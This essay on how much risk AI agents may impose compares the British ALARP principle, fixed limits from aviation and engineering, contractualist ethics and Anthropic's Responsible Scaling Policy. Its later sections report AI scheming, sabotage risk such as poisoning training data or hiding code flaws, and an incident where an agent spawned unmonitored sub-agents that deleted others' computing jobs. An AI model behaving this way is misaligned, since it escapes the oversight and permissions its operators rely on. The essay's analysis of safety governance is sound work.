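The ALARP duty takes its meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh a risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and may omit a physically possible precaution only by proving that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), a guide for pipeline operators, cites another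 passage from the case, under which the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

In symbols, let C be the cost of a safeguard, H the value of the harm it would prevent, and m a multiplier that grows with the risk people already face. The operator must adopt the safeguard unless

C > mH

An ordinary cost-benefit test is the special case m = 1. HSE's staff guide *ALARP "at a glance"* says the presumption is always that the operator will adopt the safeguard, so ALARP isn't a simple balancing of costs and benefits.

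No court has defined the multiplier m. HSE wrote in 1992 that neither regulators nor industry had asked for a definition, since both saw drawbacks in regulating by arbitrary numbers. Inspectors do have rules of thumb. At the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, HSE suggested a multiplier of up to 3 for workers. For the public, it suggested 2 when the risk was low and 10 when it was high. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which HSE wrote for inspectors of hazardous installations, uses at least 1, and possibly 2, near the broadly acceptable region and at least 10 at the edge of the unacceptable region. Between those points, the multiplier is a matter of professional judgement.

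In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million. At that value, the operator of a plant just below the ceiling would have to install a safeguard expected to save one life even if it cost £10 million. For a plant near the bottom of the tolerable region, the most the operator would have to spend on it could be £1 million or £2 million.

Economists object that if £10 million saves one life at a chemical plant and would save ten on the roads, spending it at the plant means nine more deaths. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* (Jones-Lee and Aven, 2011) examines this conflict between gross disproportion and conventional cost-benefit analysis, which recommends a safety improvement only if its benefits at least equal its costs. One defence of the multiplier is that it provides a margin for error. HSE tells inspectors that estimates of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by a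 factor of ten or more, so a safeguard that appears to cost five times what it is worth could easily be worth its cost. Estimates for agents are likely to be at least as uncertain, which is a reason to use a large multiplier for them.

These rules of thumb may change. In June 2025 HSE said it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, most of which date from 2001, but did not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework. Government, regulators and the nuclear industry have also agreed on ways to apply ALARP more proportionately, set out in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*.

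### Where the benefits of the activity come in

The ALARP test compares the cost of a safeguard with the harm it prevents, and leaves out B, the benefit of the activity itself. Suppose two chemical plants pose the same risk to their neighbours, and one makes a vital medicine while the other makes hair dye. If a £3 million valve would remove the same risk at each plant, the test requires either both plants or neither to fit it, so the medicine's greater benefit doesn't entitle its maker to run a riskier plant.

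In its 1992 summary of the tests for industrial risk, HSE wrote that a safety regulator has to ask whether making a nuclear station safer is worth the extra cost, not whether the station's benefits outweigh its overall costs. HSE left it to Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks. Its wording elsewhere in the document can obscure this division of roles. There, HSE wrote that operators must reduce a risk to the lowest practicable level, "bearing in mind the benefits flowing from its acceptance" as well as the cost of reducing it further.

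Benefits thus enter the British system at two points outside ALARP, the choice of the ceiling and the decision to permit the activity at all. Koessler and colleagues say regulators should always consider benefits when choosing the ceiling. The British limit of 1 in 10,000 already reflects an assumption that the activity does some good, because it is meant for people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society".

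Planning decisions near chemical plants show how this can work. HSE advises councils to refuse most new housing where a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, doesn't object on safety grounds where the risk is below 1 in a million, and looks more closely at each case in between. HSE explained in 1992 that its planning criteria assumed an average benefit from each development, and that it was willing to discuss the implications if a council was particularly keen on one. HSE set the thresholds, and an elected council could argue that a project was unusually valuable.

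A regulator who applied only the ALARP part of this system to agents would never ask whether an agent is worth its risk. The office repair agent from the previous section caused half a death a year and prevented almost none. In a city of one million, that is a risk of 1 in 2 million per person a year, which is broadly acceptable, so the three regions would allow it. The simplest capped rule would reject it, because it also requires R ≤ qB. Parliament and public inquiries considered whether nuclear power was worth having, but for most agents, the company that sells or uses them makes that decision alone.

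### When the safeguard is less autonomy

Separating the cost of a safeguard from the benefit of an activity works well when the safeguard is a valve or a machine guard, because its price has little to do with the value of what the plant makes. Many of the most effective safeguards for agents instead remove some of the agent's autonomy, such as requiring a person to approve each action, withholding access to bank accounts, or limiting how long the agent runs unattended. The main cost of such a safeguard is the work the agent would otherwise have done, so the benefit of the activity re-enters the ALARP test as a cost.

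British guidance allows some lost benefits to be weighed against a safety measure. The Edwards judgment counts time and trouble as part of the sacrifice a measure requires, and the Health and Safety Executive accepts productivity losses that result directly from the measure as a legitimate cost.

Suppose a company uses an agent to route lorries that carry hazardous chemicals. The service is worth £100 million a year. If a person had to approve every route, delays would cost a fifth of that value, or £20 million, and the approvals would prevent £4 million of expected harm, equivalent to four deaths. The cost is 5 times the harm prevented. The lorries pass close to many homes and the risk is near the ceiling, so the regulator uses a multiplier of 8 and requires the approvals.

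The price of the chemicals then doubles. The lorries carry the same loads on the same roads, but the delays now cost £40 million. The approvals still prevent only £4 million of harm, so the ratio is 10, which exceeds the multiplier, and the company can argue that it no longer has to employ anyone to check the routes. It is allowed to impose more risk because its service has become more valuable.

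In general, if a safeguard costs a fraction f of the benefit B, the company must keep it only while fB ≤ mH, which means

B ≤ mH / f

With these figures, the safeguard is no longer required once the service is worth more than 8 × £4 million / 0.2, or £160 million a year. Below the ceiling, the capped rule now behaves like a benefit-scaled rule with a step in it.

The company might have a less costly option, such as approving only the routes that pass through towns. Suppose this costs 2% of the value of the service and prevents £3 million of harm:

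| Safeguard | Value of service (£ million) | Cost (£ million) | Harm prevented (£ million) | Ratio | Required if m = 8? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve every route | 100 | 20 | 4 | 5 | yes |
| Approve every route | 200 | 40 | 4 | 10 | no |
| Approve town routes only | 100 | 2 | 3 | 0.7 | yes, as part of approving every route |
| Approve town routes only | 200 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 | yes |

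At the lower value, the company can't choose the cheaper option, because HSE doesn't accept a less protective measure when a more protective one is reasonably practicable. At the higher value, it must still check the town routes. The rise in value therefore adds about one expected death a year, or £1 million of harm, instead of four. An ALARP regime with several levels of oversight to choose from would usually loosen gradually in this way.

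The effect also depends on why the service became more valuable. If the company had doubled its fleet, the approvals would cost twice as much and prevent twice as much harm, so the ratio would stay at 5. The safeguard lapses only when value grows faster than risk. This could easily happen with agents, since a more capable model may do more valuable work with the same permissions. But a more capable agent may also make fewer mistakes. The approvals would then prevent less harm, which is a better reason to relax them.

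HSE's guidance offers some protection against a lapse. HSE says that relaxing a control should be exceptional, and gives as examples new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought and a large fall in the number of people at risk. It doesn't list a rise in the product's value, which would help keep the original company's approvals in place. But a competitor that started after the price rise would have no existing control to relax. It could argue from the start that checking every route was grossly disproportionate, and the two companies would face different rules for identical agents.

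A regulator could also be stricter about which losses count. When a safety measure raises productivity, HSE doesn't let companies subtract the profits they might make by selling the extra output, because these depend on the state of the market. A regulator could exclude lost profits for the same reason. The wages of the people who approve routes would count as a cost of the safeguard, but the profits the company hoped to make from faster deliveries would not. The ratio would then change much less when prices rose. But this rule could also exclude real losses to society, such as when medicines reach patients late.

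The ceiling applies whatever the regulator counts. If the agent would exceed L without the approvals, the company must keep them or stop using the agent, even if the service becomes ten times as valuable. The further below the ceiling an agent operates, the more its benefits can raise the accepted risk. Most British industries operate far below HSE's ceilings, so if a regulator copied those ceilings for agents, accepted risk could rise many times over before any agent reached a limit.

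### ALARP in safety cases for AI

Some researchers now want AI developers to use ALARP in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety policies. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for advanced AI have drifted from the original method. AI developers tend to test a finished model and argue that it does nothing dangerous, whereas an aircraft maker has to justify its design decisions from the beginning, and a test flight without a crash would not be sufficient evidence. Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards early, reduce each one during training and deployment, and document why they accept the remaining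 risk.

A training method from OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced a model's rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. In a safety case, the developer might accept what remains as residual risk. Under ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), the developer would also have to list further safeguards, such as a second model that monitors the first or narrower permissions for the agent, and adopt each one unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed. Developers rarely publish that kind of argument, and ALARP would be useful for agents even if it only made developers write the argument down.

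Feakins and colleagues also propose ALARP for catastrophic risks. They observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem infinite and so would the risk. They suggest ALARP eases this problem because a developer could still deploy the model if reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate.

This doesn't follow from the ALARP test. If the harm is infinite, any safeguard that makes it slightly less likely prevents infinite expected harm, so no finite cost can be disproportionate. The developer would have to adopt every such safeguard, including not deploying the model. If the harm is finite but enormous, the developer can weigh a safeguard's cost against the harm it prevents, but must first show that the risk is below the ceiling. HSE held that some consequences are too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood".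 The brief discussion of ALARP by Feakins and colleagues includes neither a ceiling nor a multiplier, so it omits the part of the British framework that matters most for catastrophes.

Their proposal is also unclear about who decides. They write in one place that regulators, users and developers need to agree on how much residual risk to tolerate, and in another that the "risk owner" decides whether to accept it. In Britain the operator makes the ALARP argument, but an inspector can reject it and the courts have the final word. Without an outside authority that can reject the argument, ALARP lets a company decide for itself when to stop spending on safety.

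Critics often say ALARP is too vague to constrain anyone. HSE admits that no simple formula exists for it, but replied in 1992 that the right stopping point is usually easy to see, because at some stage the next improvement costs far more or achieves far less than the one before. It conceded that where cost rises smoothly with safety, the principle doesn't give enough information to decide where to stop.

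The risk from giving an agent more autonomy often seems to rise gradually. A company could lower the limit above which payments need approval from £10,000 to £9,000 and then to £8,000, and no single reduction would be obviously excessive. But some changes in autonomy raise the risk sharply. Letting an agent send a payment is much riskier than letting it draft one, and deleting a file matters much more if the company can't restore it. A regulator could require approval where the risk jumps like this and leave the finer settings to the company.

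The lack of established good practice is a more serious problem. According to HSE, inspectors can settle the great majority of ALARP questions by comparing an operator's precautions with an agreed standard, without any calculation. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that advanced AI has no such standards and call for research to develop them.

For new technology, HSE expects operators to follow any existing good practice that applies and then consider what else they could do, with the presumption that they will do it. Where uncertainty is large or the worst case could harm many people, HSE expects them to adopt any measure that looks reasonable at first sight. They can't reject a measure just because they estimate that it costs too much if the evidence for that estimate is too weak. For agents, this would probably mean requiring human approval of dangerous actions from the start, at least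 until there was good evidence that the approvals prevented little harm.

Good practice would also solve much of the lost-autonomy problem. Once HSE recognises a standard, it expects every operator to follow it or to show that an alternative controls the risk at least as well. If human approval of hazardous routes became such a standard, the competitor that arrived after the price rise would have to provide it too, regardless of the result of its own calculation. But HSE also accepts that good practice can come from trade federations' guidance. If the companies that sell agents wrote the first standards after autonomy had become very profitable, those standards might not require human approval.

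## The case for limits that benefits cannot raise

A capped rule still lets a company impose more risk, up to the cap, when its agent becomes more valuable. Some philosophers object on principle, because the people who face the extra risk may not be the people who gain. Engineers often use a fixed limit for practical reasons, holding every operator to one failure rate however much the operator earns.

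The philosophical argument begins with risks that never turn into harm. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) imagines that A puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at B, who is asleep, and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire and B never finds out, but A has still wronged B. A bystander could rightly have used force to stop A, and no amount of pleasure for A or an audience would have justified the act. A natural explanation is that people have a right not to be put at risk of harm, as well as a right not to be harmed. If they do, adding up what other people gain from a risk is not enough to show that it is permissible.

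Taken literally, a right against having risk imposed on you forbids almost everything. Making toast creates a chance, perhaps one in billions, of a fire that kills a neighbour. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) examines two ways to avoid this result. The right could apply only to risks above some threshold, or people could be allowed to infringe it for good reasons but owe compensation. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and thinks the paralysis objection seems fatal to the right unless someone can say where the threshold lies.

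Regulators routinely use risk thresholds, but Smith describes two cases that a threshold on each person's risk handles badly. Suppose the threshold is a one in 500,000 chance of harm. In the first case, A picks a six-chamber revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet, and plays Russian roulette on B. B's chance of dying is one in 600,000, which is under the threshold, yet A still seems to wrong B. In the second case, A can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, exposing one neighbour to a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, or in a river, exposing a million people to a one-in-a-million chance each. The threshold rules out the pond but allows the river, even though dumping in the river has about a 63% chance of harming somebody. Agents that serve millions of people can also spread small risks widely, so they need a limit on societal risk as well as on individual risk.

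McCarthy, one of the philosophers Smith discusses, sets no threshold. On McCarthy's view, every imposed risk infringes a right, but strong enough reasons can justify the infringement, as when someone who will otherwise die takes another person's medicine without asking. This explains why dumping in the river is worse than dumping in the pond, since it infringes the rights of a million people instead of one person. But for making toast to be permissible, the desire for it would have to outweigh the neighbours' rights, and rights that can be outweighed so easily would offer little protection against a profitable agent. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, also counts the rights of the people who impose risks. This seems reasonable, because a ban on driving, cooking and building would take away a great deal of freedom, but someone must still decide how much risk that freedom justifies.

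### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, offers a more precise test. An act is right only if the person doing it could justify it to every individual under a principle that none of them could reasonably reject. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. Contractualists compare individuals' complaints one at a time, without adding them up. Nobody with a headache has a complaint as strong as Ann's, so contractualists would save her however many people had headaches.

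When a harm is only a risk, the comparison depends on whether we make it before or after the harm occurs. The gas company's agent from the first section would cause three deaths a year and save $500 million. Suppose the company passes the savings on to 50 million customers, so that each saves $10 a year. Judged after the fact ("ex post"), the agent looks indefensible, because nobody could tell a dead customer's family that $10 off someone else's bill was worth the death. Judged beforehand ("ex ante"), each customer accepts a 1 in 17 million chance of death in return for $10. At the shipping industry's figure of $7 million per death prevented, avoiding that risk is worth about 42 cents, so every customer comes out ahead.

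Johann Frick, a philosopher who defends ex ante contractualism, imagines a virus that will kill a million children. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one leg in each child. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die. If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the first vaccine has an expected value of 8 for each child and the second 9.99. A parent who cared only about their own child would choose the second, and so does Frick. Ex post contractualists choose the first, because some child will almost certainly die under the second, and that child's complaint is stronger than a complaint about a paralysed leg.

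Neither version gives a limit that ignores benefits. The ex post version comes closest, but it again leads to paralysis, since almost any useful activity will eventually kill someone if enough people take part. The ex ante version lets a person's risk rise with that person's own benefit but not with anyone else's. It would allow the gas company to expose its customers to the risk, but not a passer-by who doesn't receive the $10 benefit.

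Rüger thinks ex ante contractualism gives too much weight to not knowing who the victim will be. In one example, a villain holds 26 hostages and will either kill one, Zeta, or injure the other 25, lowering each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. Contractualists would spare Zeta. But if nobody knows which hostage would be killed, each has an expected well-being of 9.62 if the villain kills and 9.52 if the villain injures, so Frick's theory implies letting the villain kill. Rüger can't see why hiding the victim's identity should matter. Similarly, a company may know that its insulin-dosing agent will fail a few patients badly without knowing which ones, and if ignorance makes the risk easier to justify, the company has a reason not to find out. Frick excuses such ignorance only where it would cost too much to investigate. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes a middle position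 that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under.

### Failure rates that ignore revenue

Engineers apply fixed limits without settling any of this. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a compilation of safety standards, includes these maximum failure rates:

| Failure | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Farm building that people rarely enter (Europe) | 1 in 74,000 a year |
| House or office (Europe) | 1 in 780,000 a year |
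| Grandstand or concert hall (Europe) | 1 in 10 million a year |
| Damage to a reactor's core (United States) | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Large release of radioactivity (United States) | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Aircraft failure that seriously injures or kills a few passengers | 1 in 10 million per flight-hour |
| Aircraft failure that kills many people | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |

Safety limits for buildings become stricter as the consequences of failure become worse, regardless of the operator's revenue. A concert hall that sells out every night has to be as sound as one that struggles to fill its seats. The American building code holds hospitals to a stricter standard than homes, and homes to a stricter standard than storage sheds. If acceptable risk rose with benefit, a hospital could be allowed to collapse more often than a shed. One reason for the stricter standard is that when a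 useful building fails, people also lose the use of it, often when they need it most. The same will be true of any agent that a hospital or a power company comes to depend on.

Engineers derived the one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft from past accident rates, as Spouge and Skjong explain. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight-hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Engineers split the resulting rate of one per 10 million hours equally, and arbitrarily, among about 100 possible failures. A regulator couldn't do the same for agents, because nobody can list their possible failures. It would be easier to adopt another European aircraft rule, that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. For an agent, this could mean that no single mistaken step may wipe a hospital's records or shut down a pipeline.

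A limit on failures per flight-hour does not cap total harm. If airlines fly twice as many hours at the same failure rate, twice as many aircraft crash. The harm the limit permits therefore grows with the amount of flying, and so roughly with the benefit.

### Holding accidents constant as traffic grows

European air traffic policy closes this gap by limiting the number of accidents. In 2003 Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic control across Europe, set the aim that accidents and serious incidents caused by air traffic management should not increase and should fall where possible. SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic control, has the same target for fatal accidents, "irrespective of traffic growth". Spouge and Skjong interpret Eurocontrol's aim as treating the current number of accidents as the most that society will tolerate.

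Let K be that number of accidents a year, V the number of flights, and r the accident rate per flight. The policy requires

r ≤ K / V

If air traffic doubles, the permitted risk per flight halves, so each passenger is safer and the total number of accidents does not rise. More flights bring more benefit, so the limit on each flight becomes stricter as the benefit of flying grows, which is the reverse of a rule that allows more risk as benefits grow. European railway policy is less demanding. Member states must maintain safety and improve it where reasonably practicable, but regulators measure safety by accident rates, so the number of accidents can rise with traffic.

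Spouge and Skjong call the air traffic target very demanding for a growing industry, partly because a collision takes two aircraft, so the number of close encounters grows with the square of traffic. To keep the number of collisions from rising, the chance that an encounter ends in a collision has to fall by a factor of four when traffic doubles and nine when it triples. FlightGlobal's account of Eurocontrol's plans gives the same figures and adds that traffic had tripled in 25 years. SESAR's planners expected it to triple again by 2020, so they set a goal of making air traffic management ten times safer.

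International practice has been less consistent. In 1966 the target for mid-air collisions over the North Atlantic was 4 fatal accidents per 100 million flight-hours. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) lowered it as safety improved, to a total of 1.5 across the three dimensions in which aircraft can stray, but did not change it between 1995 and 2015, the year of Spouge and Skjong's review. ICAO's limit therefore followed safety improvements the industry had already made, while Eurocontrol's aim commits the industry to improvements it has yet to make.

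Suppose agents carry out 100 million tasks a year and cause 50 serious accidents, such as emptied bank accounts or wiped databases. Then the number of tasks grows tenfold.

| | Tasks a year | Accidents allowed | Allowed rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before growth | 100 million | 50 | 1 in 2 million |
| After growth, same rate | 1 billion | 500 | 1 in 2 million |
| After growth, same number of accidents | 1 billion | 50 | 1 in 20 million |

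A benefit-scaled rule would also allow 500 accidents if each task were worth as much as before, and more if agents had moved to more valuable work. Under the Eurocontrol principle, each task would have to become ten times safer. If accidents come from agents interfering with one another, for instance by editing the same records, encounters could grow a hundredfold, and each encounter would then have to become a hundred times safer.

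Reducing risk as use grows may be easier for agents than for aircraft. An airline has to fit a new safety device to every plane, but a company can correct a flaw in all copies of an agent at once, for about the same cost whether they perform a million tasks or a billion. Growth also brings in revenue to pay for these corrections.

However, if the principle covers only agents, it can rule out a change that reduces total accidents. Suppose people used to do the extra 900 million tasks and had a serious accident once in every 100,000 tasks, or 9,000 a year. If agents take over this work and keep their existing accident rate, they cause 450 a year. Accidents involving agents then rise from 50 to 500, which breaks the limit, even though total accidents fall from 9,050 to 500. K should therefore cover the whole activity, whoever performs it, as Eurocontrol's limit covers all air traffic. A regulator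 would also have to divide K among competing companies, including new ones with no accident record to hold constant.

### Proposed limits for AI

Researchers have proposed several limits for AI that benefits could not raise. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) write that "intolerable risks are absolute" and that no benefit could justify failing to make reasonable efforts to avoid them. They want regulators to give guidance on weighing benefits against risks below that level, so under their proposal greater benefits could justify more risk only up to a fixed limit.

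Because risk estimates are uncertain, they also recommend setting limits at the point where a model adds substantially to a risk, before the risk becomes severe. For models published so that anyone can modify them, they suggest a limit about halfway to human expert ability. They argue that some limits should apply regardless of the developer's safeguards, because users can bypass or remove nearly all of them. They reject using models already on the market as the only baseline, because each release would then make the next, slightly more dangerous one look acceptable.

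For autonomy, Raman and colleagues propose limits that include a model's ability to copy itself, to carry out open-ended machine-learning work critical to improving models, and to substantially speed up AI research. These limits are not entirely consistent, because they include self-replication even though Raman and colleagues say the threshold should come several levels before it. They also cite OpenAI's finding that its o3-mini model, released in early 2025, showed potential to accelerate AI research, so the industry was already approaching one of these limits when they proposed it.

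A more direct approach is to limit a system's agency. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, split agency into three parts: how rigidly a system holds its preferences, how far it operates without asking for help, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. They propose measuring each with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Software would then adjust that activity until the probe's reading matched a chosen level between −1 and 1. Regulators could set lower levels for sensitive industries and prohibit anyone from developing or deploying a system above a hard ceiling.

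Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that their approach still needs testing. Even if the probes work, they would measure only part of an agent. The software around a model can restart it each time it gives up, which makes the agent persistent even if the model isn't. A ceiling on agency would also sacrifice much of an agent's commercial value, because persistence without supervision is much of what customers pay for. Any limit that benefits can't raise will sacrifice some benefits, so this loss doesn't refute the proposal, but it makes it important that the measure tracks danger and not just usefulness.

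A regulator could instead limit the damage an agent can do. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* defends the principle that it is wrong to impose a risk of repairable harm on a scale that nobody could realistically repair. A bank could refund its customers if an agent emptied 1,000 accounts, but probably not if it emptied ten million. The principle would therefore restrict how many accounts one agent can reach, and the regulator could set that limit without knowing the probability of failure.

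The most prominent proposal is a political campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. In September 2025 the campaign, which has more than 300 well-known signatories, asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. It defines a red line as a ban on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". It leaves the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats, but its examples include bans on AI systems that can replicate themselves without explicit human authorisation and on systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them. Its account of progress since the launch lists workshops and diplomatic meetings but no agreement. Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was still appealing for worldwide controls when governments met in Geneva in 2026.

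Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, define "red line" more strictly, as a capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards the developer adds. A limit can ignore benefits and still take safeguards into account. Aircraft regulators, for example, don't consider how profitable a plane is, but they do give its maker credit for a backup system. The 166 experts in the survey generally agreed that thresholds for AI need a justification, but they disagreed about what it should be.

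### Setting a limit and applying it

Critics of fixed limits can reply that regulators always had benefits in mind when they chose the numbers. The aircraft limit came from an accident rate that people tolerated because they wanted to fly, and Eurocontrol set K at the number of accidents Europe already had. A society that got no benefit from aviation would presumably have set K at zero.

Benefits do influence where limits are set, but that doesn't mean the limits rise with the benefits of each case. Koessler and colleagues' distinction between setting a limit and applying it answers most of the objection. A speed limit reflects the value of getting places quickly, yet a driver can't escape a fine by proving that the meeting was worth a million dollars. The limit protects other people because nobody reopens the question for each driver. It also saves the police from judging what each journey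 is worth. For agents, that calculation would be especially hard and easy to manipulate.

The distinction holds only if regulators resist pressure to relax limits for large projects. After a fatal air crash in Amsterdam in 1992, the Dutch government considered applying its limits for hazardous industry to Schiphol airport. Spouge and Skjong recount that the airport exceeded the limit on societal risk more than tenfold, and that compliance would have prevented an expansion the government considered essential to the economy. The government declared the limits advisory. A company building a chemical plant may have to obey a limit that a national airport does not, and the largest AI companies are more like the airport.

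A harder objection is that a strict limit can leave people worse off. A regulator applying one might refuse the ambulance dispatch agent, even though it prevents far more deaths than it causes. Contractualists have no reason to defend that refusal. The agent lowers the risk of death for residents in general beforehand, and the people who die without it have complaints afterwards that are as strong as those of the people it kills. Even Robert Nozick, one of the strictest defenders of individual rights, left open whether people may infringe them to prevent a catastrophe.

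These arguments are much weaker when the benefit is money or convenience. If an office scheduling agent causes a death, it has saved no other lives to weigh against it, and a million small savings don't add up to a complaint as strong as that of the person who died. From the start, a regulator could judge a life-saving agent by the total number of deaths with and without it, and give every other agent a fixed risk limit that revenue could not raise.

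## How AI companies and lawmakers weigh benefits when agents are approved

In the United States and the European Union, no regulator sets a general limit on the risk an AI agent may impose. The company that builds the underlying model mostly decides whether to release it, under a safety policy the company wrote. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first of these policies in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced limits in its policy that ignored benefits with a rule that weighs them.

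### From a limit to a balance

Through version 2.2 (May 2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relied on capability thresholds. Once a model reached one, Anthropic had to have stronger safeguards in place before going further. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company had until then committed to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whether or not other developers did the same. That commitment didn't depend on how useful a model was, so it worked as a fixed limit, with capability as a proxy for risk.

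Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the models on sale and some that only Anthropic's staff use, and it must explain whether the company believes the benefits justify the risks, and why. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company.

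The old limits remain as recommendations to the whole industry. Under one of them, a developer whose agents have wide access inside important organisations should make a strong argument that the agents won't commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it, and says it can't commit to following all the recommendations on its own.

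Anthropic's standard is closest to the benefit-scaled rule from the first section, R ≤ qB. But Anthropic gives no value for q and no units for R or B, so two people who agreed on all the evidence could still disagree about whether a model passes.

Anthropic accepts a ceiling on risk in some circumstances, which depend on its competitors and arise once the company has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model. This roughly means a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

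- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it can, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match or exceed their safety, and will delay if necessary.

Neither commitment applies when a competitor close behind has safeguards that are weak or that Anthropic can't assess. Anthropic admits that it often won't know which situation it is in. The ceiling therefore does not apply in a close race between secretive companies, when the pressure to cut corners on safety is greatest.

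Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026 without changing the risk-benefit rule. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) narrowed the definition of a highly capable model. The acceleration test would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it equally, leaving overall progress no faster. The change matters because the commitments about competitors begin only at this threshold.

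The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's rewrite of the policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite had expected some people to be upset. In a forum post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, the employee wrote that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. GovAI concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow.

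### What Anthropic counts as a benefit

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first under the new policy, focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. One of its four subjects is sabotage, in which an agent with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them in ways that make a future catastrophe more likely. An agent at an AI company could alter the results of safety research, hide flaws in code or poison the training data of later models. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible". It had found no sign that the model consistently pursued dangerous goals, thought the model too unreliable on complex tasks to deceive its testers, and monitored most of its staff's use of the model for coding.

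Anthropic also listed the benefits it provides as a leading AI company. It gives nonprofits discounts of 70–75%, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its research tools in the previous 28 days. It also develops safety methods that other companies can copy, and advises policymakers. Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the work kept it in a position to provide such benefits. It put no value on any of them, so nobody could check the conclusion by comparing total costs and benefits.

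Nearly all of these are benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier, whichever model it sells. The shipping formula at least used the revenue of the particular ship. If every model that keeps Anthropic competitive gets credit for everything the company does, the test can't identify an agent that is too risky for the little good it does, such as the office repair agent described earlier. Anthropic's February justification relied mostly on low risk ratings, but the company acknowledged that its account of benefits might become "more load-bearing" as risks rose.

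Benzinga reported in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) that by August Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, formerly the sabotage category, from "very low" to "low". The company thought its existing arguments would probably still support the lower rating, but recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It still found that its models passed the societal cost-benefit test. Neither report gives a value for benefits, so outsiders can't tell how much further the risk could rise before the models failed that test.

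Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its products. In February, Anthropic had called serious sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with very little human oversight. The low rating therefore depends on how well people and other models check the agents' work. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes a lapse in that checking, which the August report disclosed. An employee whose AI use nobody was monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran without monitoring or permission checks. Anthropic noticed only when an agent deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident.

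Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for disclosing such failures but said of its cost-benefit conclusion, "They would think that." A company has an obvious conflict of interest when it judges whether the world is better off with it in business.

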